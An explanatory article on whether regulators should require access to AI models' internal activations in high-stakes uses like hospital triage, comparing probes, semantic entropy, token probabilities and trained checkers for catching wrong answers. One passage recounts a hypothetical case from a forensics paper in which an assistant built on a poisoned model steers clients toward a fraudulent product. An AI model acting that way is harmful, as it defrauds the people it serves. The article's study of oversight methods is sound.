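# Should regulators require access to internal activations in high-stakes AI deployments?

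## What would a rule on internal-activation access require, and of whom?

Activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers a neural network computes at each layer while processing an input. A language model produces them for every piece of text it reads or writes, but they are usually discarded within moments, and the person reading the model's answer never sees them. They can help check that answer. For example, small classifiers called probes use activations to estimate whether an answer is wrong. The question for regulators is whether to require AI systems in medicine and other regulated fields to allow this kind of monitoring.

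The case for requiring access is that activations may carry signs of error that don't appear in the text of an answer, and that the companies and hospitals responsible for an AI product often cannot inspect its underlying model. The case against is that access could expose the model owner's trade secrets and patients' private details, help someone copy or attack the model, and add costs, and that some checks need only the model's text. Two papers on AI auditing, a neighboring field, differ in emphasis. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should at minimum be able to query a system and see its outputs, and that access to the full development pipeline is often unnecessary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concludes that closer scrutiny requires deeper access.

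### A triage assistant and the model inside it

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant for its emergency department. A nurse types in what a new patient reports, and the assistant suggests how soon a doctor should see them. The seller is a device manufacturer, which puts the finished medical product on the market and answers to the regulator for it. The manufacturer did not train the language model inside the product. It pays a vendor to use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. It can reach that model only through an API, which means its software sends text to the vendor's servers and gets text back.

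One afternoon the nurse enters "woman, 58, jaw pain and nausea for an hour". The manufacturer's software adds its own instructions, perhaps with a page of the hospital's triage protocol, and sends the lot to the vendor. There a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer mixes in information from the preceding text and puts out a new list for each token. Those lists are the activations. From the last of them the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out, turns the logits into probabilities:

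P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If the only possible tokens were "urgent", "routine" and "immediate", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 67, 24 and 9 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "urgent" would rise to 87 percent. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to choose the next, until the answer is complete.

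At the higher temperature, about one draw in four would produce "routine" and send a patient with a possible heart attack to the waiting room. The nurse sees a single word either way. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) trace such variability to the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the drawing of tokens.

### What each level of access reveals

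Black-box access allows only sending inputs and seeing outputs, so the manufacturer learns that the model answered "urgent". Grey-box access adds partial internal information, most often the token probabilities, so the manufacturer would also learn that "routine" had a 24 percent chance. White-box access adds the rest: the activations, the weights (the parameters learned in training) and the gradients, which measure how the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly.

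Activation access is narrower than white-box access. It means being able to read activations, or run a monitor on them, without necessarily seeing the weights. The software that runs the model needs a monitoring hook, a point where a program can do this. Casper and colleagues describe a related arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. They also distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and internal test results.

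Researchers disagree on whether grey-box access includes activations. Casper and colleagues count a view of some activations as grey-box access, as does *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a grey-box investigator has the prompts, logs and configuration of a deployed product but nothing from inside the model. A statute that used the term "grey-box access" without defining it would leave open whether the term covered activations.

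Commercial APIs offer little beyond black-box access, and what they offer varies. Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints (the addresses at which software can call a model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23 percent of those they could reach returned token probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each step. OpenAI and Google both document an option to return up to 20, according to the survey of APIs in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026). But a user reported on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the newer models returned no probabilities where Gemini 2.5 Flash had. Anthropic's compatibility layer, which lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software, ignores requests for probabilities and leaves the field empty, according to the company's *OpenAI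 SDK compatibility* page. A manufacturer that built a safety check on token probabilities could lose it by moving to a newer model. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are available only through APIs that withhold activations.

### Who sees what, and who answers for it

The nurse and the hospital see the assistant's suggestion and learn, hours or days later, what was wrong with the patient. The manufacturer sees the prompts it sends, the text that comes back and whatever version name the vendor reports, and it may see patient outcomes if the hospital shares them. The regulator sees what the manufacturer files. Only the vendor can read the activations, and it ordinarily never hears whether the woman with jaw pain had a heart attack. Developing a probe for monitoring requires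 both activations and a record of which answers were wrong, and ordinarily no party has both.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident with the same structure. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace the behavior to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, working from its logs, can partly explain it with medium confidence. The regulator has only the harmful outputs, reaches a low-confidence conclusion, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The scenario illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

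A manufacturer may be legally responsible for a model it cannot see inside. In *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states that a manufacturer using bought-in software it does not fully control "still bears the responsibility" for the device's continued safe and effective performance. The guidance is not binding, and its examples are operating systems and printer libraries, but its definition seems wide enough to cover a rented language model. The FDA kept to the same principle in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. According to a law firm's summary, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), manufacturers would remain responsible for showing that their own device is safe and effective, even though they may lack visibility into the model's training, limitations or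 updates. All this assumes that the triage assistant counts as a medical device. The hospital and its staff keep their ordinary duties of care toward the patient under liability law and professional rules.

### The choices inside a rule

"Requiring access" could therefore mean quite different obligations. The legislator has to settle who gets access, when, and what the vendor releases. The table gives five of the many possible combinations for the triage assistant.

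| Who gets access | When | What the vendor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Before approval | Supervised use of the model on the vendor's own servers |
| Independent auditor | Once a year and after major updates | Enough access to run tests, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Device manufacturer | On every answer | A monitor's score |
| Hospital | On every answer | A warning beside the suggestion, passed on by the manufacturer |
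| Accident investigator | After a patient comes to harm | Stored records of the disputed answer |

Whether the vendor releases raw activations or only a monitor's scores makes a large practical difference. In a model with 80 layers that computes 8,192 numbers per token at each layer and stores each number in two bytes, the activations for one token fill about 1.3 megabytes, and those for an exchange of 1,000 tokens fill about 1.3 gigabytes. A monitor's score for the same exchange is a single number. Requiring raw activations for every patient would create an enormous archive of sensitive data. If the rule required only scores, the recipient would have to trust whoever built and ran the monitor.

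An investigator's right to see activations after an incident would need to come with a duty to store either the activations themselves or the means of recomputing them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposed order of volatility for AI evidence puts activations at the most fragile end, since the hardware may overwrite them within or between requests. Recovering them usually requires recording equipment that was in place before the incident. A cheaper option is to recompute them. Activations depend on the text and the weights, so a vendor that has kept the exact tokens and the exact version of the model can rerun them and get nearly the same numbers. The match may not be exact because logits fluctuate between identical requests, as Chauvin and colleagues observed on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Recomputing is impossible if the vendor has retired or altered the model without keeping the original version.

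### Auditing a model and monitoring an answer

An auditor examines a model over many inputs, for days or weeks, and reports on how it tends to behave. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, though two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A triage monitor has perhaps a second or two to score each answer while the nurse waits, and it has to do this thousands of times.

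Much of the literature on access concerns audits. Casper and colleagues argue for access because it gives auditors more tools, such as stronger attacks on the model and retraining that brings out dormant abilities. Those tools may reveal that a model is dangerous, but whether a monitor catches a wrong suggestion for one patient has to be tested separately.

Internal evidence does not automatically help an auditor either. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages and varied only the evidence it received. When Yoo supplied internal evidence from another model instead of notes on the passage, the reports cited more items (10.1 on average, up from 3.9), but human reviewers rated them less well grounded in the passage (3.25 versus 4.52 on a five-point scale). With internal evidence from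 the wrong case, 39 of the 60 reports still scored at least 4 for correctness while badly misusing the irrelevant material. The experiment used a small model to audit policy passages, so it does not test probes in triage. It does count against a rule that would give inspectors raw internals and require nothing more.

An audit's findings can also go out of date. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 companies every hour for more than four months and looked for shifts in the token probabilities. At Fireworks, a company that hosts models, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and some of the changes may have been harmless. But a hospital whose assistant passed an audit in January cannot assume that the same system is answering in June. Continuous monitoring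 would at least cover the current system's answers, although a probe trained on the old version may need retraining.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

A monitor for the triage assistant should flag wrong suggestions but not correct ones. Hall Render reports that the FDA is considering both under-escalation, which may delay needed care, and over-escalation, which may lead to unnecessary care and use up staff time. Below, a "positive" case is a wrong suggestion of either kind, not a sick patient.

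Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 are wrong. The monitor flags 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong suggestions it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Its specificity, the share of right suggestions it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged suggestions that are wrong, is 80 out of 170, or 47 percent. If the assistant improves so that only 10 suggestions in 1,000 are wrong, and the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the monitor flags 8 wrong suggestions and 99 right ones. Its precision falls to about 7 percent, so more than nine in ten of the warnings nurses see would be false.

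All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. Researchers commonly use AUROC when they want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the monitor gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the AUROC is 0.83.

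*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.862 for a checker that estimates whether a model's answer is correct without access to the model's internals. A hospital could not work out from that number alone how many warnings its nurses would see in a shift, or how many would be false. It would also need a threshold and the assistant's error rate among its own patients.

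## How do monitors estimate whether a model's answer is wrong?

When the triage assistant answers "urgent", nobody yet knows whether it is right, so a monitor estimates the chance of error from signs that tend to accompany errors. The model may give a different answer when run again, spread its probability over several tokens, or produce activations that resemble those from earlier mistakes. Which of these signs a monitor can use depends on its access to the model, and every method misses some kinds of error.

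### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest black-box method is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. For the woman with jaw pain, the manufacturer's software might get back "urgent, confidence 85 percent". Wang and Zhang describe several refinements. The prompt can ask for reasoning before the number, or for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers. These methods work through any API and usually cost little more than the answer alone.

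A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates the rest of its text. Wang and Zhang note that the number may reflect a way of speaking learned in training more than the chance of being right, and rewording the prompt can change it. A manufacturer can correct a steady bias. If answers marked "90 percent" are right 70 percent of the time, the software can display 70. But if the model assigns 90 percent to nearly every answer, no correction will separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

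### Comparing repeated answers

A model that spreads its probability over several answers will usually give more than one of them if asked repeatedly, because the software draws tokens at random. The manufacturer's software can send the same prompt ten times and count how often each answer appears. If seven of the ten answers are "urgent", the agreement is 0.7. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so a second model compares them in pairs. It can judge whether one answer implies or contradicts the other, or convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close the lists are. Some methods also reword the input each time to catch answers that depend on phrasing.

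Semantic entropy condenses these comparisons into one number. The software groups the answers by meaning, so that "urgent" and "a doctor should see her within minutes" fall together, and then computes

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where the sum runs over the meaning groups C, and p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms come to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30. An even split into two groups gives 0.69, which is lower than the result for 7, 2 and 1 even though the largest group is smaller, because entropy also depends on the number of groups.

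Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, whether they are right or wrong. If the model treats jaw pain as a dental problem and answers "routine" all ten times, the woman's case gets the most reassuring score possible. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often models gave consistent wrong answers on seven sets of questions. On a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, all the sampled answers fell into one meaning group for 39 percent of the questions the models got wrong. On synthetic financial texts full of easily confused names, the figure was 99 percent.

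Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms, such as when two neighboring urgency levels are both defensible for the same patient. Grouping the answers can introduce errors too. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose similarity passed a threshold, which they set between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the dataset. If the threshold is too loose, "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" may land in the same group, and if it is too strict, paraphrases count as disagreement. The score is also the same for every answer to a question. If the sampled answers split 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.80 whichever of the three answers the nurse sees.

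Hayes and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times the normal inference compute. The software can send the requests in parallel, so the nurse doesn't have to wait ten times as long, but the manufacturer pays for every answer. Counting answers requires only black-box access, but some versions weight each answer by its token probabilities, which may be why Ou and colleagues classify semantic entropy as a white-box method.

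### Training a second model as a checker

Another black-box approach is to have a separate model read the question and the answer and estimate whether the answer is correct. Hayes and colleagues built such a checker, Pinocchio, by training an open model with 8 billion parameters on 32,419 responses from seven language models. They graded the responses on 15 of the 20 benchmarks by matching them against reference answers, and used GPT-5-mini to grade those on the other five. Pinocchio reads a question and a response once, computes logits for two tokens meaning "correct" and "incorrect", and uses softmax to turn the logits into a probability that the response is correct. A version with 0.8 billion parameters ranks answers about as well, so the checker can run with little compute.

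The checker relies on two kinds of evidence: how hard the question looks for the model that answered it, and how the answer reads. Hayes and colleagues tested whether the checker was only detecting hedging words such as "maybe". Deleting these words from every response raised its AUROC by 0.0015, and inserting them lowered it by 0.0185, so hedging words alone explain little of its performance. The checker is still weakest on the most difficult benchmarks, where correct answers also contain hedges. It would presumably have trouble catching a fluent wrong answer to a question that looks easy.

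Using such a checker with a new model or at a new hospital requires some local data. On four models it wasn't trained on, Pinocchio's probabilities were off by 0.26 on average. Adjusting them with about 100 labeled examples reduced the average error to 0.06. Pinocchio's training also cut questions off at 1,500 characters and responses at 800, so a prompt containing a page of triage protocol would probably not fit.

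### Measuring hesitation from token probabilities

With grey-box access, a monitor can measure uncertainty from a single answer. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, compute the entropy of the model's choice at each token:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of the k-th most likely token, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. When the assistant gives "urgent" 67 percent, "routine" 24 percent and "immediate" 9 percent, the entropy H is about 1.2 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three options. If "urgent" had 100 percent, H would be 0.

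The monitor needs only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, not those of the whole vocabulary, which may run to more than 100,000 tokens. In 180,000 tokens generated by a Mistral model, the tokens outside the top ten typically had a combined probability of less than 0.01 percent. The method adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated these probabilities.

Moslonka and colleagues first average H over all the tokens in the answer, which can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If only the urgency word in a 60-token answer is uncertain, its 1.2 bits become an average of 0.02. Their improved version therefore also uses the highest values in the answer, and sets the weight of each input using roughly hundreds to thousands of labeled examples.

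Token entropy measures uncertainty over wording as well as substance. If a model splits its probability between "urgent" and "high priority", its token entropy rises even if the two mean the same thing. Confident errors are a more serious problem. Pawar and colleagues tested whether token probabilities could expose wrong answers that the model had repeated consistently, where semantic entropy is 0. The probabilities often did, but depending on the dataset, between 21 and 56 percent of these errors showed less token uncertainty than a typical correct answer. Pawar and colleagues therefore also tried a monitor that uses semantic entropy when the sampled answers disagree and a classifier based on token probabilities when they all agree.

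### What commercial APIs return in late 2026

A manufacturer that rents its model may not be able to get token probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of late November 2026, tells developers to remove requests for them unless "reasoning effort" is set to "none". This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so a monitor cannot use token probabilities with either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a manufacturer would have to give up the reasoning to get the probabilities.

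Even a model that returns probabilities may return too few. GPT-5.4 gave Pawar and colleagues the probability of only one candidate for each token. That shows how likely the chosen token was, but not whether the remaining probability belonged to one strong alternative or was spread across hundreds of unlikely ones. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported server errors when they asked several GPT-5 models for two or more candidates, though one user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4.

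Google introduced log probabilities (logprobs) for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that logprobs requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had worked until the day of the post, then began to fail. A reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that the lack of support is intentional for the 3.X models.

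Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. An error message quoted on OpenAI's forum says only that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". One plausible motive is commercial, since token probabilities carry more information than text and can help a competitor imitate a model. They may also be less useful in reasoning models. By the time such a model writes "urgent", it may already have chosen that word in its hidden reasoning, so a probability near 100 percent would show only that it copied its own conclusion.

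API restrictions also affect repeated sampling. OpenAI's guide tells developers to omit the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, so a manufacturer cannot adjust how much its ten answers vary. Anthropic's compatibility layer, which also withholds token probabilities, requires a separate request for each answer. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own servers faces none of these limits and can record the full token probabilities and the activations.

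### Reading activations with a linear probe

The standard white-box monitor is a linear probe. It takes the activations h for one token at one layer and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation in h by its weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. For example, if h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and b is −0.6, the products add up to 0.9, the total is 0.3, and p is 0.57. In a model with 8,192 activations per layer, training the probe means fitting 8,193 numbers. Running it requires only access to the activations and takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with tens of billions to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

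Training starts with answers that someone has labeled right or wrong. The developer runs each answer through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b so that p is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. To do this, the developer usually minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a wrong answer. For example, raising p from 0.57 to 0.9 on a wrong answer lowers the loss from 0.56 to 0.11.

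The hard part of training a probe to detect wrong answers is getting good labels. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each such detail and label it as supported or not, and they treated details with insufficient evidence as fabricated. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 84 percent of 50 cases. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, the labeling system caught 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. A probe trained on such labels learns some of their mistakes, and testing it on the same labels cannot fully reveal them. For a triage probe, clinicians would need to review past suggestions, since a patient's outcome alone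 does not settle whether the advice was sound, and someone with a heart attack who is sent to wait may still recover.

The developer also has to choose which layer to probe. Obeso and colleagues attached their probes 95 percent of the way through the model's layers, which is layer 76 in an 80-layer model. Another common approach is to train a probe at each of several layers and keep the one that does best on a validation set. The chosen probe then needs to be tested on new answers, because it may have scored best partly by chance.

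Choosing the alarm threshold requires labeled answers too. Suppose the hospital accepts false alarms on 10 percent of correct suggestions. The developer scores 900 correct suggestions that the probe did not train on and sets the threshold so that 90 of them score above it. At the same false-alarm rate, the best probes that Obeso and colleagues built caught about 70 percent of the fabricated details in long answers, a rate they judged too low for high-stakes use. When they also had the model abstain whenever a score crossed the threshold, reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

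To build those stronger probes, Obeso and colleagues added LoRA adapters, small sets of extra trainable weights, to the layers below the probe. The adapters improve detection but also change the activations and therefore the model's answers, although a penalty during training kept the change very small. A plain linear probe only reads activations, so a rule requiring vendors to provide a hook for reading them would cover linear probes but not adapters, which modify the running model.

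### Scoring each token or the whole answer

A token-level probe scores every token as the model writes, so the software can highlight a doubtful drug name or stop the answer partway through. The probe's training labels have to mark where the error is, and often only a fragment is wrong. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002", the last two digits may be the only mistake. Their training method therefore rewards the probe if at least one token in a fabricated detail scores high, and requires every token in a correct detail to score low.

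A whole-answer probe gives each answer a single score, for example from the activations at the last token. It needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, which is far easier to collect than a label for each statement. But it cannot show which statement is wrong, and a long answer may contain both good advice and a dangerous error.

Token-level monitors also raise more false alarms on longer answers. Obeso and colleagues measured their 10 percent false-alarm rate per detail, so an answer with 20 correct details would set off two false alarms on average. A hospital that looked only at the published rate could badly underestimate the number of warnings.

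A whole-answer probe may suit the triage assistant better. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors lie in how real things are related to each other, and their labels were not designed to capture those errors. If the assistant classifies jaw pain as "routine", for example, the symptom and the triage category are both real, but the pairing is wrong.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

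A developer without right-or-wrong labels can train a probe to predict semantic entropy instead. The developer samples, say, ten answers to each of several thousand questions, computes the entropy for each question and marks it as high or low. The probe then learns to predict the mark from the activations of a single run. Repeated sampling is needed only for training, so the deployed monitor uses about as little compute as any other linear probe.

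Kossen and colleagues proposed these semantic entropy probes in 2024. According to Obeso and colleagues, the probes are competitive with full sampling but perform somewhat worse. They also share its blind spot for errors that the model makes consistently. If the model gets a question wrong in the same way ten times out of ten, the training data labels that question "low entropy", so the probe learns to give such questions a reassuring score.

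### Why a probe belongs to one model version

Each weight in w applies to one position in the list of activations, and what that position represents depends on how the model was trained. The 4,000th number in one model's list has no fixed relation to the 4,000th in another's, and the lists may differ in length. Updating a model can also shift its activations. The old probe would still produce scores between 0 and 1, with no error message if they no longer indicated whether an answer was wrong, so someone has to test it again after each update.

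A probe attached to one model can check text written by another if the probe's model reads that text. Obeso and colleagues tested this by passing one model's answers through a second model fitted with an adapter-based probe. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe checked its own model's answers. A manufacturer could do the same with an open-weight model and would need only the text from the vendor. The result weakens the case for compulsory access because it suggests that much of the useful signal does not depend on the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Errors were harder to detect in text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller models lacked the knowledge to check it. That would matter for a manufacturer that rents a leading model but can run only a smaller one itself.

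### When a probe learns topic or style

A probe learns whatever separates wrong answers from right ones in its training data, which may not be error. Suppose the triage assistant has handled 500 adults with 25 mistakes and 500 children with 125. A probe that detected only whether the patient was a child would reach an AUROC of 0.70 on these cases, but within either group it would do no better than guessing. It would flag every child, including the 375 with correct suggestions, and miss all 25 errors among adults. Similarly, a probe could learn to detect length or hesitancy if wrong answers in the training data happen to be longer or more hesitant.

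A developer can check whether a monitor is only detecting hard questions by computing AUROC separately for each type of patient, or by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Hayes and colleagues ran the second test on their text-based checker, using 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others did not. The checker still ranked the correct answers higher, even though question difficulty could not distinguish them from the wrong ones.

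Obeso and colleagues provide less direct evidence for activation probes. Probes trained on general factual questions worked about as well on medical questions they had not trained on, and reasonably well on mathematics problems. This would be unlikely if the probes had learned only to recognize topics. However, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. A hospital should therefore ask for results on triage notes like its own, broken down by patient group.

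## Do internal signals detect errors better than black-box measures?

Activation probes are clearly better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty at finding errors in long answers. On short factual questions, probes do better in some comparisons and worse in others. But most of these comparisons are between a probe trained on thousands of labeled answers and measures that involve no training. When the alternative is also trained on labeled answers, most of the gap disappears.

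### Long answers

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes, which detect invented names, dates and citations, with three measures that need no training: semantic entropy, token entropy, and perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens it chose. The table shows the AUROC of each method on two sizes of Llama, an open-weight model family from Meta. The datasets are LongFact (requests for detailed factual answers), HealthBench (medical questions), TriviaQA (short trivia questions) and MATH (mathematics problems). The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH.

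| Test set | Model size | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Perplexity | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact | 70 billion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 70 billion | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 8 billion | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
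| TriviaQA | 70 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH | 70 billion | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The plain linear probe beat the best untrained measure by 0.09 to 0.23 on the two sets of long answers, LongFact and HealthBench. On HealthBench answers from the larger model, the linear probe caught 65 percent of the invented details, compared with 26 percent for semantic entropy, when each was set to flag 10 percent of the correct details.

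Semantic entropy suits questions with one short answer. Two four-paragraph answers to the same medical question will differ in many details even if both are correct, which may explain why semantic entropy did poorly here. On short trivia questions, the smaller model's token entropy beat the linear probe, and on mathematics problems its semantic entropy matched the probe.

Some of the probes' lead may come from the labels. The same automated system labeled the long answers for both training and testing, and only the probes could learn its labeling patterns.

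### Short answers and confident errors

Studies before 2025 also disagreed about short texts. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers, or probes, on activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that these probes failed simple tests of generalization, according to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). Also in 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that entropy-based measures did better than probes on knowledge questions.

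Newer work suggests that the better method depends on the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy, a black-box measure that needs no training, with a trained linear probe on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probe used only the activations for the question, before the model had written anything. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy did better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 to 0.813) and Ministral 8B (0.823 to 0.750), the probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 to 0.844), and the two tied at 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B.

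Semantic entropy and the probe made different mistakes, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.34 to 0.54). Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including some wrong ones. The probe's scores still varied across these answers and often indicated a higher risk for the wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues therefore fed both scores into a small classifier, which generally did better than either score alone.

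Adding a correctness probe to entropy-based scores helped most clearly when Phillips and colleagues set a low target error rate. They had Ministral answer biomedical questions and abstain whenever the risk score was too high, aiming for errors in at most 15 percent of the answers it gave. With the entropy-based scores alone, the system could meet that target only by declining nearly every question. Adding the probe let it meet the target while answering more of them. On the hardest dataset, which consisted of open-ended medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

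*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a probe that tracks how each layer changes the activations and whether those changes follow the model's attention to earlier text. The researchers tested it on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets. It beat both perplexity and length-adjusted entropy in all 12 model-dataset combinations, leading the better of the two by 0.02 to 0.16. However, each probe had trained on examples from the dataset it was tested on. On datasets they had not trained on, the new probe and two older designs all performed worse on average, though the new one's performance fell least.

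### Detecting a planted error without predicting a wrong answer

A probe's very high AUROC can be misleading if the probe detects something other than a wrong answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small open models arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number, such as one ten times too large, and had the model continue as if it had produced that number.

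A linear probe told the corrupted problems from the clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for all five model variants. None of the measures based on token probabilities exceeded 0.70. But a corrupted step does not always lead to a wrong final answer. When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, it did little better than chance.

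Suppose the triage software converts a patient's temperature wrongly before the model assesses the case. A probe like this one might flag the incorrect temperature nearly every time without helping the nurse judge whether "urgent" was the right answer. The planted error was also visible in the text, so a program that redid the arithmetic could have found it without access to the model.

The models' own confidence scores were no more helpful. They were almost all either the highest or lowest value, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable. When the probe gave a warning, telling the model to recheck its work or redo the previous step made correct answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score worked better. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four answers and made none wrong, which is encouraging,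 but the sample is very small.

### Black-box checkers that have also had training

Training on labeled answers can by itself produce a gain as large as the one probes show over semantic entropy. Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio, their trained text-only checker, with simpler black-box methods on 1,953 held-out answers. Asking the answering model for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.610, and using a language model as a judge gave 0.532. The best simple baseline on the full set, which combined stated confidence with answer length, reached 0.649. Pinocchio reached 0.863, a gain of more than 0.2 without any access to internals. The probe studies used different questions and models, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Even so, the lead of Obeso and colleagues' probes over semantic entropy cannot be attributed to activations alone.

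Pinocchio was also tested on 13 models it had not been trained on, a harder test than most probes have had, and its mean AUROC was 0.814. It scored 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained, 0.783 on Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.863 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three are closed models of the kind a device manufacturer might rent.

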